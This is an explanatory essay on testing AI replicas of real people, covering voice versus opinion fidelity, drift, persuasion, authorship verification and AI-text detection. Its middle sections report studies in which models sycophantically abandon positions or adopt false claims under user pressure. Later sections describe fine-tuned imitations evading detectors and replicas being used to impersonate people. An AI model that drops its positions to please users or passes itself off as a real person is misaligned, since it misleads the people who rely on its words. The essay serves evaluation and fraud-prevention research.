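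If a model writes the reversed version, the text may pick up the model's writing habits and fail for that reason. It is safer to reverse a real message by hand, changing as few words as possible, and to make an equally small edit to the version that keeps her view.

People or a model should produce the stance score by judging which side each text takes. Software that measures similarity of meaning is a poor substitute, because two opposite answers about the same car park share most of their meaning. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's explanations of their answers with their replicas' explanations. A model's ratings of how well the reasons matched were not significantly related to the texts' measured similarity after the researchers controlled for how much of the person's reasoning the interview covered.

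### A real test with topic in place of opinion

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, ran something close to this design on the abstracts of AI research papers. They wanted to know whether their style classifier, which attributes an abstract to one of 203 authors, really measured style. They varied whose paper the abstract described and whose style it was in:

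| | Attributed to the target author |
|---|---|
| **Target's paper, target's own writing** | 53.2% |
| **Target's paper, model imitating the target** | 49.8% |
| **Target's paper, model's neutral style** | 31.0% |
| **Someone else's paper, model imitating the target** | 0.3% |
| **Someone else's paper, model's neutral style** | 0.0% |
| **Guessing** | 0.5% |

A neutral abstract of the right paper scored 31%, while an imitation of the author's style on the wrong paper scored no better than chance. The score meant to measure style therefore depended heavily on subject matter. Popp and colleagues point out that the imitation may also have scored low because their models couldn't carry an author's style over to an unfamiliar topic. Research abstracts also leave little room for individual style, so the classifier had less stylistic evidence than it would have in chat.

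A style score contaminated by content still isn't evidence about views, because the contamination is by topic. Maya's messages for and against the flats are both about the car park, so a classifier that had learned that she often writes about parking would score both higher.

### Fine-tuning can copy the tone and lose the opinion

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, provide the most direct evidence that voice and views can come apart. They collected 216,000 replies by 26,000 people from six sources and fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on them, with a profile of the user in the prompt. On inspection, the fine-tuned model copied users' tones well, but its replies were too long and "frequently hold opposite opinions" to the real ones. A second model, acting as judge, scored how well the stance in each reply matched the real reply, from 0 to 100:

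| | Original model | Fine-tuned on replies | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News comments** | 10.3 | 7.3 | 14.1 |
| **Book reviews** | 34.1 | 25.6 | 39.5 |
| **Personal dilemmas on Reddit** | 38.8 | 22.7 | 49.9 |
| **Comments on political blogs** | 20.4 | 11.3 | 22.7 |
| **Chats with an AI assistant** | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| **Business emails** | 27.5 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the stance less accurate on four of the six sources, including all those where people mostly argue or review, probably because it rewards a model for predicting each word. A model can get nearly every word of Maya's message right and still reverse her position by missing a single word, such as "against".

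HumanLM, the researchers' own method, rewards the model for identifying the person's stance, beliefs, values, goals, emotions and manner of responding, as well as for the reply itself. Its stances were more accurate than the original model's on every source. In a live test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and then rated three models' predictions of their answer. HumanLM's prediction got the highest rating 41% of the time, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two. The test did not include the ordinary fine-tuned model.

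This evidence is limited on voice, because the researchers based their remark about copied tone on reading examples and did not run an authorship test. Their closest measure of voice, called communication, covers whether someone is direct, gives evidence or asks questions. Fine-tuning lowered that score too on five of the six sources. They also trained one model on many people, so it may have learned how commenters sound in general. Fine-tuning a separate model on each person could give a different result.

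Views can also survive without voice, since Park and colleagues' replicas did almost as well with bullet-point notes as with participants' own words.

### The missing correlation

No published study appears to have scored a set of replicas for both voice and views and reported how closely the two scores are related, though several from 2025 and 2026 come close. Until a study reports this, a good voice score shouldn't make anyone much more confident that a replica's opinions match the person's.

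Wu and colleagues scored stance and communication on the same replies. Across the seven models they compared on the Reddit data, the average scores for the two correlate at about 0.98. A better model tends to do better at everything, so this correlation doesn't show that the people whose manner a model captured best were also the people whose opinions it got right. The same judge also gave both scores, so a reply's strength in one respect may have raised its score in the other.

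Deng and colleagues' study comes closest to a comparison across people. They built replicas of 139 homeowners from interviews about windows and doors, then showed people and replicas the same adverts and marketing claims. A model rated how well each replica's reasons matched its person's. It separately rated every explanation from intuitive to analytical, and the difference between the person's and replica's ratings gave the gap in reasoning style. Replicas with a larger gap matched their person's reasons less well, but the correlations were only −0.15 to −0.25, so one measure accounts for about 2% to 6% of the variation in the other. Reasoning style is also different from voice, since someone can reason analytically while using slang.

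In the same study, some replicas received the person's written explanation of the answer they had to predict. Their agreement with the person's ranking of marketing claims rose from 0.37 to 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. Even a person's own explanation can be insufficient to predict their answer exactly, so an imitation of their wording should be weaker evidence of what they would answer.

*UXBench Pro* (2026), which tests simulated users of chatbots, reports likeness in style, content and feedback separately, because sounding like a user doesn't guarantee reacting like one. Du and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to record, for every generated reply, whether the opinion was consistent and whether the similarity in style was high, medium or low. Cross-tabulating those verdicts would show how often a reply in the right style had the wrong opinion.

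Anyone testing whether voice and views are linked will have to choose a measure of voice, and the choice matters. Across the 1,000 blog posts that Sawant generated, the highest correlation between any two of three measures (LUAR, typical traits and function words) was 0.067. All the posts came from a language model and probably varied too little for a high correlation. Even so, if measures of voice don't agree, a study that found no link between voice and views might only have used a poor measure.

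A proper study would need about 85 replicas to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability, or about 194 to detect a correlation of 0.2. The person behind each replica would have to supply enough writing for an authorship test and answer several hundred questions twice.

For a constituent reading one message, it matters more whether a replica's most convincing replies are also its most accurate, and a builder can test that with a single replica. Sewards would mark a few hundred of its replies as right or wrong about his views, on subjects where he had already written down his answers. The builder would join the right replies into one text and the wrong replies into another of the same length, then compute a likelihood ratio for each with the topical words masked. If the two ratios were about the same, a constituent could not judge a reply's accuracy by how much it sounded like Sewards.

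## Whether a replica keeps the person's views in long or hostile conversations

A constituent who dislikes AI Mark's answer on parking can object to it twenty times, and a replica that matched its person on every question in a survey might still abandon half of those opinions in an argument. Movement away from the person's voice or views during use is called drift, and it takes at least four forms. Maya, the invented opponent of flats on her local car park, shows how they differ:

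| What happens | How Maya's replica might show it |
|---|---|
| **It returns to the model's default assistant manner** | It starts using capitals and offers a balanced list of points about the flats |
| **It agrees with whoever is talking** | It supports the flats after a developer's third objection |
| **It exaggerates her traits** | It ends every message with "but there we are" and opposes all new housing |
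| **It invents views** | A neighbour asks about a bus lane she has never mentioned, and it opposes that too |

These failures can overlap, since a balanced list of points is both typical of chatbots and a retreat from Maya's opinion, but they need different fixes. Reminding a model of Maya's opinions might help if it has lost track of them, but not if it can still report them and drops them under pressure anyway.

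On its first day, AI Mark made up an answer about Iraq. Long conversations make this more likely because they move onto subjects the record doesn't cover. The model then reads the made-up answer as part of the conversation before writing its next reply, and may build on it.

### How to measure drift

The basic method comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested chatbots with simple instructions such as always replying in French. Two copies of a model, each with its own instruction, talked to each other for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced one speaker's message with a fixed test question, and checked whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on and gradually adopted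 its partner's. Current models are far more capable, but testers still ask the same question early and late in a conversation and compare the answers.

For a replica, the procedure could run like this:

1. Ask the person and the replica separately where they stand on a list of positions, and keep the ones on which they agree. Save some of the replica's early replies as a sample of its style.
2. Divide the positions at random into two groups.
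3. For one group, hold a fixed number of turns of neutral talk, about holidays for example. For the other, spend the same number of turns arguing against the position, using the same arguments in the same order with the person and the replica.
4. Ask about each position again in new words, so that neither can simply repeat an earlier sentence.
5. Count the positions that each has abandoned, and compare the replica's late replies with its early ones and with the person's writing.

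The person has to take part because people also change their minds. Here are made-up results for Maya:

| | Positions abandoned after neutral talk | Positions abandoned after counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Replica** | 10% | 30% |
| **Maya** | 8% | 12% |
| **Excess** | 2 points | 18 points |

When challenged with arguments, the replica gave up 30% of the positions and Maya herself gave up 12%, an excess of 18 points. Without Maya's figures, a tester would count all 30% as drift. Neutral conversation produced an excess of only 2 points, so most of the excess comes from the arguments rather than the length of the conversation.

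Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the excess. If Maya and her replica each abandoned 12% of the positions, but never the same ones, the excess would be zero and the replica would still misrepresent her on 24% of them. A tester should therefore count the positions that only one of them abandoned. Suppose the tester argued against 50 positions, and the replica abandoned 15 and Maya 6, including 4 that both abandoned. The replica alone abandoned 11 and Maya alone abandoned 2. If each were equally likely to be the one that abandoned a position alone, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

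The human control takes the most time. At a minute a turn, Maya would need about 17 hours for fifty 20-turn arguments, so five turns per argument is more realistic. A tester can copy a replica's conversation at every turn and ask the copy a test question without affecting the original, but asking Maya repeatedly would start to influence her.

People or a judging model should decide whether a position has changed. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating conversations between simulated people, instead measures the distance in meaning between the first and later answers to the same question. As with Maya's texts about the car park, this measure could miss a complete reversal.

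Voice has to be measured separately from views. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had models play eight invented customers, then tested whether short runs of characters in the messages were enough to tell the customers apart. A score of 1 meant perfect separation and 0.5 meant guessing, so a model that gave every customer the same bland voice would score near 0.5. They scored whole conversations, but a tester could score the opening and closing replies of a dozen replicas separately to see whether the replicas' voices grow more alike. Konnelly and colleagues also counted habits such as hedges, filler words and polite phrases. Similar counts would reveal exaggeration, because a habit would appear more often in the replica's late replies than in the person's own writing.

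### Drift in friendly conversation

A replica can drift from its persona even when nobody is arguing with it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which a model (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of two open-weight models) played an invented student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, judging models rated the student's latest messages for 18 symptoms, giving a total symptom score between 0 and 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

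Repeating the full description of the student at intervals slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. In the best method, a second model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a specific correction. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the average still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. Roughly six points of that drop came before the first correction could take effect, so a builder should start correcting early. A builder should also correct towards the real person's habits rather than the replica's opening messages, which may already be wrong.

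There was no human control, and a real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation went on. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models kept answering in character when asked about the persona directly, but showed less of it in their unprompted behaviour. A tester who uses only test questions could miss this change, so the style comparison should use ordinary replies.

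In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 characters and recorded their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the models' normal behaviour, which gave a direction running from role-play towards the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end, while ghosts and bards lie near the role-play end. Shifting the activations away from the assistant made the models take on roles more fully, but larger shifts often made their style mystical and theatrical.

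Lu and colleagues were worried about models slipping out of the assistant role, whereas a replica can fail by slipping back into it. Their models left the role mainly when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on itself, and stayed close to it on coding and how-to questions. A constituent who asks AI Mark how to appeal against a parking fine might therefore be more likely to get a generic assistant's answer than one who asks how it feels to lose a vote. This is a guess, because the study didn't test replicas.

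Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, studied models that play the human side of a conversation with a chatbot. They found an internal direction for the user's role, and the signal along it weakened as conversations went on. Strengthening this signal in simulated mathematics students made their writing more like that of real students. But the simulated students overdid the behaviour in their instructions, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users, and the change sometimes seemed to hide differences between individual profiles. Making a replica sound less like an assistant could therefore exaggerate the person's traits or make the replica less specific to that person.

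### Giving in to pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned models a position to defend on each of 100 debate topics. The user then disagreed four times in the same words and gave no argument, so the user's disapproval was the only reason for a model to change sides.

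The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct held its position for an average of 0.83 replies out of five and switched sides 2.63 times. The 72-billion-parameter version averaged 4.90 replies, and GPT-4o averaged 4.67. The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to be part of the reason models abandon their positions. In five of six pairs, all but the largest Qwen model, the version without that training was more likely to keep its position in the second reply.

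The way a prompt assigns a position also affects how long a model keeps it. The small Qwen model kept its position for 1.10 replies when the prompt told it to think independently, and for 4.02 when the prompt had it reason as somebody called Andrew. GPT-4o, which rarely gave up its position anyway, did not improve. The Qwen result is mildly encouraging for replicas, which always speak as somebody else.

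Five replies are too few to show how a model copes with a determined opponent. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had one model play a stubborn, mistaken user who adapted each challenge to the last reply, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the model being tested stated the user's false claim or stereotype as its own view:

| | False claims, within 5 turns | False claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
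|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model never gave the correct answer. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, so a reminder would probably not have helped in those cases.

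These models were assistants defending facts or rejecting prejudice. A replica might do worse, because only Maya's material leads the model to express her opinion about the car park. *SPINE* also found that models collapsed far more often under adaptive challenges than under scripts written in advance. The comparison with a human needs a script, so it will underestimate how far a skilled opponent could push the replica.

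A builder should therefore run a separate adversarial test with an opponent that can adapt. The test should include emotional appeals, which Tang and colleagues found were the tactic most closely associated with giving way. It should also include pressure that only a replica faces, such as false claims about what its person has said or done since the replica was built. AI Mark's testers tried to provoke horrific statements, but a fidelity test should also look for mild, reasonable statements that Sewards disagrees with, which are harder to notice in a transcript.

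Telling a model to stand firm helps it keep its views under pressure, but can also change its voice. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. In the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, the models gave up a well-supported position because of pressure alone 33% of the time on average. An instruction to put accuracy first cut this to 5%, but it also made most of the models colder. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings, or overrode their choices, in 5.5% of the relevant conversations without the instruction and 41.8% with it. Given such an instruction, a replica of a kind person could keep all of that person's opinions but no longer sound like them.

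### Inventing a view and sticking to it

A model can agree with its own earlier statements and still misrepresent the person it is playing, so consistency alone doesn't show fidelity. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models play invented patients, students and chat partners in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. A judging model compared every line with the persona's description and with the speaker's own earlier lines. When a small Llama model played the chat partners, it scored 0.99 out of 1 for agreeing with its earlier lines but only 0.62 for agreeing with the description.

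Both checks would miss an invented view. If Maya's replica consistently opposed the bus lane, its lines would agree with one another and wouldn't contradict the description, which doesn't mention bus lanes. Abdulhai and colleagues then used agreement with the description as a reward in further training, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. This should help keep a simulated patient from recovering from depression in a few turns, one of the faults they wanted to fix. But the reward doesn't train a model to say that the person it represents has never discussed something.

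To test whether a replica invents views, the tester lists subjects that are missing from its material, including some on which the person has no opinion. The tester asks about one half of the list at the start and the other half after a long conversation, and counts how often the replica states a definite view where the person has none. If the rate rises, the conversation itself is making the replica more likely to invent views.

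### Tests on replicas of real people

The results so far come from invented personas, assigned positions or ordinary assistants. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used real people and had a human control. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss one controversial topic per group. Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, exchanged posts and had four-minute chats with each of the other three, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers built a replica of each participant from demographic details, the first rating with its explanation, and the first post, and had the replicas hold the same discussion.

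In the human groups used for testing, the spread of private opinions (the standard deviation of the four ratings) shrank by 0.10. Among replicas running on Llama 3.1 8B, it shrank by 0.34, so the replicas moved toward agreement much more than the people did. One participant began with a rating of 1 on whether mainstream news organisations do a good job and still called them very biased in the last round. That participant's replica said it had changed its mind and finished with a rating of 6.

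Fine-tuning the model on other groups' discussions reduced the shrinkage to 0.06, slightly less than in the human groups, and this participant's new replica finished at 1. But Chuang and colleagues report that the fine-tuned replicas still made errors in predicting how individuals' opinions would change, so a group of replicas can match the average shrinkage without the right people changing their minds.

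Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found a similar tendency with 341 real participants and 12 open-weight models. Each participant rated a political statement, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. The researchers correlated these revisions with the gap between the participant's rating and the others'. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for replicas built with 11 of the 12 models, averaging 0.47 for the six models that don't reason before answering. Whether a person changed their rating only weakly predicted whether their replica would.

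In one contrary result, Peng and colleagues asked people and their replicas to consider the opposite side of an issue, and the replicas changed their views less than the people did. The wording was slightly different for the replicas, which may explain the result. Models may also conform to other speakers but not talk themselves out of an opinion as people sometimes do. If so, a replica could be too easy for a constituent to persuade but change its views too little when reflecting alone, and a single measure of how readily it changes its views would hide both faults.

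Proma and colleagues built their replicas from demographics and personality scores, and Chuang and colleagues added only one opinion and a post. None of these tests involved a long or hostile conversation. Researchers do not appear to have published a study in which they argued at length with a replica built from a person's interviews or messages and then put the person through the same argument.

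### Should a good argument change a replica's mind?

The human control makes sense only if a replica should change its views when the person would. Some builders would prefer that its views never change. On this view, a replica is a fixed record of what the person has already said, which suits the delegate model of representation. Its answers are easy to check, and a hostile user can't get it to take a new position. A fixed replica will also usually match the person, because people often ignore new information or adjust their beliefs only slightly, according to research cited by Proma and colleagues.

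The alternative is for the replica to represent how the person reasons, which suits the trustee model. Maya opposes the flats because residents need somewhere to park. If the developer adds an underground car park, she might well change her mind, and a replica that still opposed the flats would be holding to her conclusion when her reason for it no longer applied. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a test of persuasion on simulated people, links its personas' opinions to the experiences and concerns behind them, so that an argument has to address what bothers the person. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding adherence to a fixed persona may penalise justified changes of view.

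Those who would judge a replica against the person's fixed record can reply that "it was persuaded" would excuse any failure to keep the person's views. The builder also partly controls how easily a model changes its mind. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), researchers gave agents a list of beliefs, each with a strength, and set how open-minded they were. Different settings produced different rates of belief change. A builder could match the settings to the person's history, but could also choose whatever made the replica pleasant to talk to.

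The disagreement depends largely on whether a model can predict which arguments would persuade a particular person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges and mark the replies that change their view. The study collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't, and had eight models play the original poster and judge each reply. The best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

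GLM-4.7 was too hard to persuade, rejecting 62% of the arguments that had changed the poster's mind, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was too easy to persuade, accepting 75% of those that hadn't. People were more open to replies that brought in new material, but the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. All the models became harder to persuade when they judged as outside observers instead of playing the poster, so the wording of a replica's prompt can affect how firmly it holds a view.

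An updating replica beats a fixed record only if more than half of its reversals are correct. Suppose Maya hears arguments against 100 of her positions and reverses 12 of them. A fixed record is right about the other 88. Compared with that score, an updating replica gains a point for each reversal it gets right and loses one for each reversal she wouldn't have made. With GLM-4.7's error rates, it would get about 5 reversals right and 24 wrong, for a score of 69. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's error rates, it would score 32.

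These models had read only one post by each person, and a replica with years of Maya's messages might do much better. To find out, researchers need people who have left a long written record and noted which arguments changed their minds and which did not. The forum may have some, since people can post there more than once. Researchers could build two replicas of each person from everything they wrote before a certain date, one that keeps to the recorded views and one that updates them, and test both on the arguments the person met afterwards. They should also ask the person again some weeks later, because people sometimes concede a point out of politeness and then return to their old opinion.

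Until someone does this, keeping to the record is probably safer for a replica of a politician. If a constituent makes an argument the politician hasn't answered before, the replica could say so and pass the argument on to the politician. Sewards was already reading every transcript, and he could change the record himself if an argument convinced him.

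## Whether a faithful replica can be told from the person, and whether it should be

Suppose one of Maya's neighbours gets a message about the flats from her account and doubts that she wrote it. Authorship verification tests whether Maya or somebody else wrote it. Machine detection, which companies such as Pangram and GPTZero sell, tests whether a human or a model wrote it. Neither is enough here, because the message could have come from Maya, another person using her account, or her replica.

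### Three hypotheses instead of two

The likelihood ratio, as Barlow and colleagues set it out, compares only two hypotheses, that the candidate wrote the document and that the candidate did not. "Did not" covers every other human and every model, although a stranger and a replica would produce very different texts. A tester can separate them by estimating how probable the message's features are under each of the three hypotheses. The probability of each hypothesis is then proportional to its prior probability multiplied by that estimate. In this invented example, the features are 6 times as probable if Maya wrote the message as if another person did, and 12 times as probable if her replica did:

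| | Prior probability | Relative probability of the features | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maya** | 80% | 6 | 4.80 | 72% |
| **Another person** | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1% |
| **Her replica** | 15% | 12 | 1.80 | 27% |

An ordinary authorship test compares Maya only with other people, so its likelihood ratio of 6 would count as evidence that she wrote the message. But the message makes it less likely that she wrote it, because her replica was even more likely than she was to produce it.

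A builder testing a replica is more likely to make the opposite mistake. Suppose an authorship test gives these average distances from a sample of Maya's messages, where lower means more alike:

| | Distance from Maya's sample |
|---|---|
| **Maya's other messages** | 0.20 |
| **Other people's messages** | 0.37 |
| **Maya's replica** | 0.40 |
| **Replicas of other people, on the same model** | 0.60 |

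The test rejects the replica, which is farther from Maya in style than a stranger is. But replicas of other people are 0.20 farther from her still, so this one must have learned something of her style. Much of the remaining distance may come from the model itself, because style embeddings may partly detect machine text, as Zeng and Nini suspect. A builder who concluded from the rejection that the replica had learned nothing from Maya might add more of her messages, when the problem was the way the model writes.

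A test can also succeed for the wrong reason. The style embedding that Abbas tested scored the author's own continuation above GPT-4o's 82% of the time, but the comparison included no text by other people, so the embedding may have done well partly by detecting machine text.

Machine detectors have a similar problem with people whose writing wasn't in their training data. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*, describe a classifier trained to separate one person, A, from a model. It has to assign a text by a second person, B, to either A or the model, and if it chooses the model, B would be falsely accused of using AI. Adding B's writing to the training data fixes the problem for B but not for anyone else who is missing from it. They argue that detection should work like verification, which decides whether a text is close enough to one known source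 without modeling everybody else.

The latest models can attempt all three comparisons. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and used separate prompts to ask whether a human or an AI wrote it, which company's model wrote it, or which person wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, though neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been published. But the models did poorly at naming a person when the text looked AI-written, which Desai and colleagues attribute to a prompt that asked for a human author. That prompt didn't allow the answer that a model was imitating someone. The method also depends on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by writers it didn't know and identified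 none of them, so a tester would have to supply samples of Maya's writing.

### A matching style can still be predictable

A text can pass an authorship test and still be recognisable as a model's. In *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, Jemama and Kumar (2025) had five open-weight models imitate the writers of academic essays. When a model had only a statistical profile of the writer's style, its imitations passed an authorship test less than 7% of the time. When it had two of the writer's paragraphs, they passed at least 91% of the time, and when it continued an essay from its first half, they passed at least 96.9% of the time.

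The two researchers then measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/15, the perplexity would be 15. Under GPT-2, an old and small model, the human essays had an average perplexity of 29.5 and the imitations about half that (the paper gives both 15.2 and 16.07). About 90% of the imitations scored below 20, compared with about 15% of the human essays. Imitations that matched the style better were not consistently less predictable.

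Low perplexity is compatible with the finding that models use a more varied vocabulary than people. Perplexity is low when another model would expect each word, and vocabulary is varied when a text seldom repeats its own words. A model can therefore write text with both properties by choosing words that are new to the text but predictable in context. When Maya keeps ending messages with "but there we are", she repeats her own words, and another model would not expect them.

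Jemama and Kumar's authorship test was lenient. It didn't mask topical words, and half of it was a general-purpose embedding that responds to meaning, so a continuation could pass because it was about the same subject as the first half of the text. Zeng and Nini used stricter methods and found that imitations usually failed. Jemama and Kumar's result therefore shows that a text can pass one authorship test without looking human, but it is weaker evidence that a truly faithful imitation would still be predictable.

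A detector based on predictability can even rate a person's own writing as more machine-like than an imitation of it. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three fairly small models on the works of seven classic authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and had them continue passages from the books. They scored each detector by how often it rated a machine text as more machine-like than a human one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector based on predictability scored 94% on ordinary ChatGPT text but only 9% to 37% on the imitations, so it usually rated the real author's text as more machine-like. The model used to measure predictability was very probably trained on these famous books, which would make them unusually predictable, so the reversal may be smaller for a private person. On prompted imitations of ordinary bloggers, the same detector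 scored from 42% to 95%, depending on which model wrote them.

### What detectors and readers can catch

Detectors are now very good at recognising long texts written entirely by a model. Desai and colleagues tested them on 36,427 documents from a collection averaging about 750 words per document. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the latter given only a prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

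Detection was less accurate when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. On a smaller sample, the best models identified such prose as AI-written about 80% of the time. Some of the misses are understandable, because the category includes edits that changed only about 2% of the words. But a replica that puts an MP's recorded positions into new sentences arguably also belongs in this category.

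Detection is less reliable for shorter texts and new models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions reduce scientific abstracts to their key points and then write new abstracts from these, requested to be at most 250 words. Pangram 3.3.2, a detector its maker has since retired, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors on each company's earlier models. These caught over 99% of the rewrites by the Meta model just before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. A replica could therefore start to escape detection because its builder switched to a new model, even if it was no more like the person.

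Chat messages are much shorter than abstracts. Bevendorff and colleagues measured the variety of three-character sequences in texts and found that the averages for humans and models separated clearly only after about 2,000 characters, or more than 300 words. Jemama and Kumar's authorship test was right about 90% of the time on texts of 200 to 1,000 words, but only 70.5% on texts of fewer than 50 words.

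Mixed authorship is hard even to define. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) warns that analysts can no longer easily assume that one unaided human wrote a document. In a 2025 competition to classify how people and models had collaborated on a text, the best of 21 systems got an F1 score of 0.65 out of 1 (Bevendorff, *Overview of the ‘Voight-Kampff’ Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, 2025). Treating a "mixed" verdict as AI use catches more edited text but also leads to more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting mixed and less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positives about tenfold on admissions essays from before ChatGPT's release.

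Fine-tuning can defeat detectors almost completely. In the study of novelists by Chakrabarty and colleagues, GPTZero caught 91% of the prompted imitations and none of the fine-tuned ones, and Pangram's detection rate fell similarly. The imitations that were harder to detect were also the ones whose style expert readers preferred. Similarly, the closest imitator in Gupta and Ishihara's test passed as human most often. Newer detectors may do better on fine-tuned text, but builders can't rely on that.

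The evidence on whether people can recognise machine text is mixed. Bevendorff and colleagues cite one study in which experienced ChatGPT users recognised it almost perfectly, and another in which people found model text more human-like than human text. Knowing the supposed writer may not help much in chat. In the IMPersona experiment, acquaintances identified the best replica as a machine 56% of the time, but they also mistook the real person for a machine 29% of the time.

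### What a flag is worth

Most people still write most of their own messages, which limits how much a detector's flag can prove. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 19 machine-written messages and about 10 of the 980 human ones, so about 66% of its flags are correct.

Here are the results for the same 1,000 messages with error rates from the studies above:

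| | Machine messages caught, out of 20 | Human messages flagged, out of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The detector in the example** | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| **Perplexity below 20, Jemama and Kumar** | 18 | 147 | 11% |
| **Pangram 3.3.2 on Muse-Glimmer, Nakajima and Mizuno** | 4 | 0.2 | 95% |
| **Acquaintances in the IMPersona chats** | 11 | 289 | 4% |

About 95% of Pangram's flags are correct here, but it misses 16 of the 20 machine messages, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a person wrote the message. That estimate of 95% is also based on a single false positive in 5,000 texts. If the false positive rate were 0.11%, the upper end of its confidence interval, 79% of flags would be correct. The acquaintances knew they might be talking to a machine, and would probably accuse fewer people of being one in ordinary life.

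A flag from the same detector is much more likely to be right if the person is known to use a replica. If Maya's replica writes 500 of her 1,000 messages, the detector in the example catches 475 of them and wrongly flags 5 that she wrote herself, so 99% of its flags are right. A tester should therefore publish a detector's two error rates along with the share of machine-written messages they expect.

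### When being undetectable is the aim and when it is the harm

Someone who wants a model to answer their letters will see any sign that a model wrote them as a fault that still needs fixing. A user who reads and approves each message before it goes out can reasonably call it their own, as an MP does with a letter that a caseworker drafted. A recipient who notices that a model wrote the message may feel slighted, especially if it is a note of condolence.

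People who worry about fraud see a replica that can't be told from the person as a danger. Zeng and Nini mention the murders of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005, in which the killers used their victims' phones to text the families and mislead the investigations. A replica would let a criminal do this, even one who had never noticed how the victim wrote. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2023 warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that language models could help fraudsters imitate particular people's style.

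Defenders of undetectable assistants would be partly right to reply that making honest replicas recognisable protects nobody, because criminals will ignore any rule. Labels could even make things worse if people came to trust any message without one. These problems are a reason to give Maya a way to prove which messages are hers, but they don't show that her correspondents should have to guess.

A better approach is to identify where a message came from by something other than its style, so that the replica can write exactly as Maya does. Three methods are available, and they prove different things.

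**Disclosure** is a statement such as "Maya's AI wrote this". It takes almost no effort to add, works on a message of any length and needs no special software to read. But the sender chooses what to admit, so a fraudster will leave it out. An honest label can also disappear when somebody forwards the text.

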